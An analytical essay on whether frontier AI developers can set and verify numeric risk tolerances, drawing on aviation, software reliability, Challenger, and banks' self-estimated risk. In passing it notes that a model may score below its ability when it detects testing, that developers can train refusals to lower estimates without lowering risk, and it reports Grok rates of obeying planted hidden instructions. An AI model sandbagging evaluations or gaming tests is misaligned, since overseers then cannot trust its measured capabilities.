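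The FAA kept separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for launch and for reentry, and another limit on the risk to each member of the public. The launch limit applies to each launch, not to a year of launches. The rule doesn't cap the number of launches, and a hundred at the limit would produce 0.01 expected casualties.

Even with this much experience, the estimates are rough. The FAA rounds them to one significant digit, so a launch passes with 149 expected casualties per million launches. ACTA, a firm that analyses launch risk, objected that this raised the real limit by half. The FAA replied that a second digit would be meaningless, because two equally valid methods had given probabilities of failure about 40% apart for one SpaceX rocket. AI developers have no comparable record, so their estimates of total risk would be much rougher.

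### Putting developers' wording into dollars

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to express developers' different cyberattack thresholds in one unit. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can, among other things, automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". Because DeepMind's wording describes harm and OpenAI's describes ability, a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026.

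For each type of cybercrime, the study calculates expected harm per year:

Expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The study makes this calculation for ten types of crime, with and without AI helping the criminals, and adds up the differences.

One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The study assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion a year. It then assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of the added attempts would succeed. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network.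 The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface (an API). The study doubles this figure for models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and reduces it for models with more restricted access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
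|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with extra safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. Only the last two forms of release fall below it. To get below it without using either of those, a developer would need safeguards that cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). The comparison is loose, as the researchers say, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes.

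Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. An outside study supplies the starting figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose how to divide that sum among the ten types, how many extra attempts AI would cause and how much each form of release would change the harm. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty about the global figure, so the full uncertainty is greater.

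Some of these choices matter a great deal. Phishing, email fraud and other common crimes account for $49.65 billion of the total. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still come out at $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the reference level, so the result hardly distinguishes Mythos Preview from much weaker models. The study's second estimate of how often an attack like the simulated one would succeed, found by multiplying the chances of each step, is 8.4% rather than 60%. Using it would cut the added harm from the two types of attack on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. But the calculation also assumes that existing criminals get no benefit from AI, which lowers the estimate. If their ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm from ransomware alone would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

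These problems are visible only because the study publishes its inputs and calculations, so a critic can replace any input and recalculate, which nobody could do with a phrase like "severe scale". But the numbers are too weak to determine how a developer should release a model, and Anterola and colleagues don't use them that way. They propose a minimum threshold based on capability, which a model crosses if it can complete the simulated attack at all with a fixed amount of computing. They write that this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a quantitative limit.

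The study compares developers' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research without estimating risk. Anthropic's threshold is twice the usual rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the usual rate for "several months". If "several" means three and the starting rates are the same, both amount to an extra year of progress: 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 months for Anthropic and 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 months for OpenAI.

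### Estimates without a limit

Anterola and colleagues compared forms of release using estimates, and needed the $1 billion reference only to judge which were acceptable. Most of the gain in comparability likewise comes from estimates. If ten developers published risk estimates in the same unit, anyone could rank them, add them up or compare them with the risks of other industries, even if no developer had a tolerance.

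Koessler and colleagues concede the same about safety budgets. Suppose $1 million would prevent either two expected deaths from cyberattacks or five from biological attacks. A company that wants to save the most lives should spend its next million on biological safeguards, whether or not it has decided how many deaths are acceptable. It does need a tolerance to decide when it has spent enough. Likewise, a regulator needs a limit for the whole industry before it can divide that limit among developers.

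Transparency depends partly on publishing both risk estimates and risk tolerances. From estimates, the public would learn how much danger a developer thinks it is creating, which is arguably the more urgent thing to know. From a tolerance, they would learn how much danger would make the developer stop. Outsiders can't work that out from past estimates and releases, which show only that the developer will accept at least as much risk as it already has.

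Accountability depends most on having a limit, but it also requires published risk estimates. If a developer published a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 but kept its estimates private, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had exceeded the limit. If it published only its estimates, it would face awkward questions when the estimated risk doubled from one model to the next, but it could say each time that the new level was acceptable.

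## Can anyone check a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened?

A published risk estimate makes a developer accountable only if someone else can check whether it is roughly right. Anyone can check an insurer's estimate of how often cars crash by counting crashes. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these tolerances cover, so there is nothing to count, and critics conclude that any number would be a guess presented as a measurement. Whether they are right depends on what the number describes, because testers can measure how often a model fails at a well-defined task but not the yearly chance of a disaster that has never occurred.

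### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an activity has the same chance *p* of failing each time, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons because some were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can say only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

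The same rule gives the length of clean record that would demonstrate a tolerance:

| Limit | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per year | 300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 years |
| 1 in a million per year | 3 million years |

Pooling the records of several companies helps only a little. If ten developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, their combined 100 developer-years put the upper limit on the probability at 3% per developer per year. That is 300 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The limit also applies to next year's models only if they are no more dangerous than the old ones, which is in doubt.

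### Why longer testing doesn't close the gap

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

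Testers can also fix each bug as they find it and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

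A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that belief either. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior view of it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So a developer with ten safe releases could claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be safe. The true chance may be much higher, but the developer would need evidence beyond the record to show it.

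Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which advocates of numeric tolerances often cite as a model, is also hard to verify. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled their earlier paper's summary of the aviation software standard of the time. The standard required a very low probability of failure, acknowledged that nobody could prove it had been achieved, and substituted another method that they considered insufficient. A numeric limit can evidently exist for decades without a direct test of whether software meets it, although aircraft engineers at least have long experience with similar machines.

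### Failure rates that can be tested

The limits of testing depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could in theory confirm the one-in-a-billion figure in about 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought doubts about the test equipment then became more important.

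Some AI failures also suit this approach. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate without seeing inside the model. Their method makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a statistical curve to those scores to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates came within 1% of the true figures. But the curve doesn't fit every kind of model or input.

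Levy and Perl apply the method to an automatic braking system, whose failures are easy to define and have unintentional causes, such as rain or a dirty camera. A criminal using a language model will keep rewording a request until something works, so Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method. They also cite evidence that leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time after trivial changes to the prompt.

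A developer could still set a numeric limit on some of these failures. If a model refuses 30,000 randomly chosen harmful requests in a row, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate on requests of that sort below 1 in 10,000, and an outside tester could repeat the measurement. But the probability of a catastrophe also depends on things the test doesn't measure, including how many people will make such requests, how hard they will work to get round the refusals and what they could do with an answer.

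### When the safety argument is wrong

Without a long record, a developer has to argue that the risk is low, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

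Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two chances gives 1 in a million, so the reader's total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

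The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of an unknown error should raise a risk estimate that is close to zero, because the true figure has hardly any room to be lower. This is their reply to the objection that such an error is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. The correction matters much less for larger estimates. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% has little reason to change the figure because of a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. The argument therefore counts mainly against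 claims that AI is extremely safe.

The chance that a risk analysis is flawed limits what a developer can demonstrate. A company might have a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year and estimate its risk at 1 in 100,000. Suppose an outside reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The reviewer would then put the total risk at about 1 in 2,000, five times the tolerance. Even if the company revised its own estimate to 1 in a billion, the reviewer's total would barely change. To satisfy the reviewer, the company would have to make the analysis more trustworthy or add a safeguard that works even if the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest adding a second, independent argument, because both arguments would then have to fail for the safety case to fail.

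False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure of any argument, though the physics may well be right.

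### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

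NASA went on to lose two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been.

Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. According to collectSPACE, the analysis put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*.

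All 24 flights before the accident returned safely. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, that record could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, so it was compatible with a risk of 1 in 9. Twenty-four successes were far too few to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Supporters and critics of numeric tolerances can both use this history. The managers' number was falsely reassuring, but the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 was a warning that someone at NASA was badly wrong, and it would have been harder to see if both groups had called the risk "low". NASA had also produced an estimate that was too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, which went on to land astronauts on the Moon six times, an analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and the agency's head stopped numerical risk assessment for fear of the harm such figures could do.

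### Should a judgement count as a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to arrive at a probability:

- An insurer counts how often similar events have happened. No past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI.
- An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known physics. No comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do.
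- An expert can make a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that a government can justify restricting people on that basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's success with ordinary questions is poor evidence of skill with very rare events. If one forecaster says 1% a year and another says 0.01%, both will seem right until a catastrophe happens. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to reject even the 1% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and would help even if the risk were negligible.

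One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, so a government should also want policies that help in that case. Another, Malcolm Sharpe, doubted that "the risk without mitigation" means anything for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly so that people will buy them. A tolerance avoids some of that difficulty because it applies to a particular release with its safeguards.

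If Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is right, nobody can show whether the annual risk is above or below 1 in 10,000, and that includes developers. The burden of proof can then matter more than the number. A law that required critics to prove a release too dangerous would hardly ever stop one, while a law that required developers to prove it safe enough might stop nearly all of them.

The argument became public again in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that when the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist, they assume it is based on data or an established field. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could draw on earlier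 outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, whereas Hubinger had only his judgement. Gold accepts that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants AI researchers to warn the public without them.

Gold has a point about how the figure sounds, but without a number, a warning that "AI poses serious risks" could mean a 0.1% or a 50% chance of extinction. Hubinger could answer much of the criticism by calling the figure a personal judgement, giving his reasons and saying what evidence would change it.

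An argument about extinction risk can easily depend on a number that nobody has checked. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians have a reason to work on AI safety because, if they reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000, and no experiment could distinguish between the two reductions.

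*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates by comparing AI with the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who warned against that launch also had no large trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing also has consequences. This is a good reason to use the best available estimate when deciding what to do, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate enough to show whether a developer has kept its risk within 1 in 10,000.

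### How well do forecasters do?

Researchers can at least test whether careful forecasters agree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups stayed far apart even though participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones. If the tolerance were 1% over the same period, the risk would be acceptable by the superforecasters' estimate but too high by the specialists'.

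Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups had expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters. This is only a weak reason to doubt the superforecasters' reassuring view of long-term risk, because AI can improve faster than expected without causing a catastrophe, and because the institute found no link between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

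### Breaking the risk into steps

Experts can estimate the probability of a disaster step by step, as Campos and colleagues propose, instead of guessing it all at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its analysts worked out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors could damage a reactor core, then combined the probabilities of those events. They could estimate the risk of a meltdown without data on meltdowns because valves and pumps fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

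Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI adapted the idea to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies it to cyberattacks in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the wider risk, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware.
2. Break each scenario into the stages an attacker must complete.
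3. Estimate each stage without AI, from records of real attacks and expert review.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how much help a model could give.
5. Estimate how a model with a given score would change the attacker's chances at each stage.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range of uncertainty and calculates the total, to produce a spread of possible risks.

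Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi survey for the fifth step. Anterola and colleagues note that the survey covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Language models acting as simulated experts supplied estimates for the others, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The study found that AI helped attackers most in getting into a network and running malicious code once inside.

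This method makes disagreements easier to find, because two experts with different totals can compare their estimates stage by stage. But small differences at each stage can multiply into a large difference in the total. An attack with six stages succeeds about 1.6% of the time if each stage has a 50% chance of success, and almost 12% of the time if each has a 70% chance. When Anterola and colleagues varied just two stages of an attack on a company network within plausible limits, the overall chance of success ranged from 5% to 12%.

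For cyberattacks, real-world evidence can correct at least some of these errors. Analysts have breach reports and databases of software flaws, and they can watch a model attack a practice network.

### Why biology is harder

When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons in July 2026, they decided there was too little evidence to set a numeric limit. For cybercrime, analysts have data on the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, which are the three parts of the expected-harm formula. For a sophisticated biological attack, the number of attempts in modern times is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the stages, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

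The researchers also found no test that covers a whole attack, leaves room for better models to score higher and has been validated by several groups. The closest is a series of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

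The structure of the model is uncertain too. If an attacker must complete every stage, one very difficult stage keeps the overall risk low however much AI helps with the others. But some stages have more than one way through. If a stage has two independent ways through and each works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of success, and an analyst who considered only one would underestimate the risk. Experts disagree about how many real alternatives there are.

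Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit that would apply if simulations based on expert estimates showed that a model might double an attacker's chance of success, mostly by helping with the hardest stages. The estimates these simulations would need don't exist yet, so a developer could not justify publishing a precise probability of a biological catastrophe today.

### Risks missing from the list

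Adding up scenarios also leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that traditional methods assume engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with a fixed design and purpose, but not for a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on what would qualify.

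In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer mainly criticize developers for this omission. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster. They compare managing AI risk to crossing a minefield, where a person has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines and somehow allow for the ones they can't detect. Safety frameworks do some of the first, less of the second and almost none of the third. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks they haven't identified, even if part of the estimate is a guess.

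In practice, a developer would have to reserve part of its tolerance for scenarios it hasn't identified. If its limit is 0.1% per year and its known scenarios add up to 0.08%, it meets the limit only if the unidentified ones add up to 0.02% or less. NASA's later estimate of the risk on early Shuttle flights was about ten times the engineers' figure, which suggests how large the unidentified share can be. An AI developer has no particular reason to use the same multiplier, and even less reason to assume that its list of scenarios is complete.

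### Reporting what nobody knows

Littlewood and Strigini still thought engineers should use probabilities. In 2011 they argued that every claim about a failure rate should come with a level of confidence. Sometimes this will show that there are weak grounds for trusting a system before anyone uses it, which they call "a benefit, not a defect" of the approach. An engineer who says "I am 60% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million" gives more useful information than one who says only "below one in a million".

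However, a range gives no clear answer when it includes the tolerance. Suppose a developer has a limit of 0.1% per year. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a release carries a risk of 0.01%, and a 10% chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the risk is 5%. The most likely figure is well within the limit. The average is about 0.5% (90% of 0.01% plus 10% of 5%), which is five times the limit. The top of the range, which a cautious regulator might use, is fifty times the limit. The developer is free to choose among these figures unless the tolerance is defined in terms of one of them.

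## Would developers bend their estimates to meet the number?

A numeric tolerance gives a developer a reason to want a low risk estimate. If its limit is 0.1% per year and its analysts estimate 0.3%, the developer has to add safeguards, hold back an expensive model or find reasons to lower the estimate. The last option is the cheapest, and the developer usually controls the analysis. Koessler and colleagues count this incentive among the arguments against tolerances, although they also expect a limit to curb motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Both effects could occur together, because a developer bound by a fixed limit can still dispute the risk estimate.

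### Three ways to reach a lower figure

Suppose a developer's tolerance for some disaster is 1 in 10,000 per year, and its analysts think the true risk is about 1 in 1,000.

The managers could lie by publishing a figure of 1 in 20,000, or by telling the analysts to leave out the worst scenario. Deliberately understating the risk tends to leave traces, such as earlier drafts and unhappy employees, so an investigator has some chance of proving it.

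The managers could instead pick the most convenient of several reasonable analyses. Competent people would make different choices about which scenarios to include, which experts to ask and how to turn a test score into a chance of harm. The managers may sincerely believe they picked the best analysis, since people tend to look harder for mistakes in bad news than in good news.

The developer could also lower the estimate without reducing the risk. If the estimate depends on how often the model answers a set of dangerous questions, the developer can train the model to refuse those questions. The estimate falls, but a criminal who words a question differently still gets an answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

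Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. NASA's managers may have honestly believed that the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000.

### How far honest choices can move an estimate

Picking a convenient analysis can change the result a great deal. Suppose five teams each estimate the risk by a defensible method, and one standard deviation in their estimates is a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of such estimates would fall between a tenth of the middle value and ten times it. That much disagreement is realistic. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

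The lowest of five values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the middle. Since 10^1.163 is about 15, the lowest estimate will typically be about one-fifteenth of the middle one. If the middle estimate is 1 in 1,000, the lowest is about 1 in 15,000, which is within the tolerance, and the company can publish it without saying anything false.

The size of the effect depends on how many estimates the company can choose from and how widely they scatter:

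| Estimates to choose from | Lowest estimate, if they scatter by a factor of 3 | Lowest estimate, if they scatter by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 times too low | 3.7 times too low |
| 5 | 3.6 times too low | 15 times too low |
| 10 | 5.4 times too low | 35 times too low |
| 20 | 7.8 times too low | 74 times too low |

"Too low" here means below the centre of the estimates, and that centre could itself be wrong. Variants of one model share most of their assumptions, so their estimates vary less than those from independent analyses, but an analyst might run twenty variants in an afternoon.

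### What banks did when they measured their own risk

Banks provide the best evidence of how companies behave when they use their own estimates to meet a risk limit. Regulators let banks calculate their own risk, and later events showed how accurate those calculations were.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Older international rules based the requirement on broad categories of loan. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

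Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened next. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 of the largest chose to use their own models. These banks couldn't switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans. So for several years, each bank's default estimates determined the capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others. Two banks might have lent to the same company, with one loan under each system, and both had to estimate the company's probability of default.

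For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22–29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. This reduced the requirements by 12.5–17.5%. Losses on the loans with lower estimates were similar or higher, so these loans were not safer. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

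Behn and colleagues found that a bank's estimate for an existing borrower didn't change significantly when it moved that borrower to the new system. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform, and the bias was greater under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, because the models became less accurate once banks could save money through them. They acknowledge other interpretations but think banks most likely used their discretion to reduce their requirements, which they stress is different from outright fraud.

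A bank's trading risk is easier to check, because the actual gain or loss is known the next day. Under the Basel rules, a bank reports a "value-at-risk", a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed its figure an average of 0.63 times per quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. They exceeded their figures an average of 0.54 times per quarter, which looks consistent with accurate reporting.

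But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit the whole market. Banks seem to have understated their risk when reporting it would have hurt them most. The pattern was also stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

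*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines the modelling choices themselves. Regulators let banks choose among several ways to simulate losses and decide how much past data to use. These choices led to systematic differences in reported risk, and banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. This resembles the example of the five teams, in which every option is permissible and the company picks one that suits it.

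### How regulators responded

Bank regulators had expected some under-reporting and already had a penalty for it. They multiply a bank's value-at-risk by three to set its capital requirement for trading. The multiplier starts to rise at the fifth breach in a year and reaches four at the tenth.

Even with 252 daily results a year, the penalty doesn't reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches through bad luck. A bank that understates its risk enough to breach its figure on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has about a 43% chance of staying below five. Even if regulators catch it, the bank has benefited from holding less capital in the meantime.

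Begley and colleagues also found that banks that had just crossed the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Banks above the threshold already face much of the extra scrutiny and cost that banks below it want to avoid, so they have less to lose by under-reporting again.

The later Basel III rules kept internal models but restricted banks' modelling choices and limited how far a model can reduce the capital requirement. The German data end in 2012 and the trading data in 2013, so neither study can show how well these changes worked. American agencies proposed further changes in March 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

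The German banks' estimates were about a quarter lower when they affected capital requirements. That is a much smaller effect than the factor of 15 in the example, although the estimates fell further short of actual default rates. But supervisors approved each of those banks' models, and the banks could regularly compare their estimates with real defaults. An AI developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe would have no such record to check its estimate against, and it could have a stronger incentive to underestimate, because the estimate might determine whether it can release a model.

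### xAI's limits on test scores

Nobody can yet study how a frontier developer would treat a published probability limit. The nearest case is xAI, which for a time put numeric limits on test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared 12 developers' policies and found that xAI and a smaller company, Magic, relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than most.

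In August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model in its *Risk Management Framework*:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. The questions came from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

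Neither figure measures the probability of catastrophe. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each answer is independent, someone who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that leads to a disaster depends on who is asking, what they can do with the answer, and how capable the model is. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes biology abilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and a 5% answer rate from such a model is more worrying than the same rate from one that knows only textbook biology.

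The honesty limit is even further from the harm it concerns. It would allow a model to lie in 49% of the test cases. xAI used it as a condition for loss-of-control risk, reasoning that a tendency to deceive might make loss of control more likely. A model could also score well because it recognises the test, as xAI acknowledges.

The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". In the LessWrong version, the writer calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. The writer also objects to how xAI handled the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI had said the results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but its limit had no exception for coding models. Future of Life Institute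 found that xAI hadn't tied either limit to a particular threat scenario or to specific safeguards.

xAI's later results show how much can depend on the choice of test. The table compares xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) with xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which it published five months later. Where xAI tested two versions of a model, the table gives both results.

| How often the model failed | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
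|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests in chat | 7% and 5% | 0% and 0% |
| Carrying out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% and 4% | 30% |
| Obeying hidden instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 5% and 1% | 33% |

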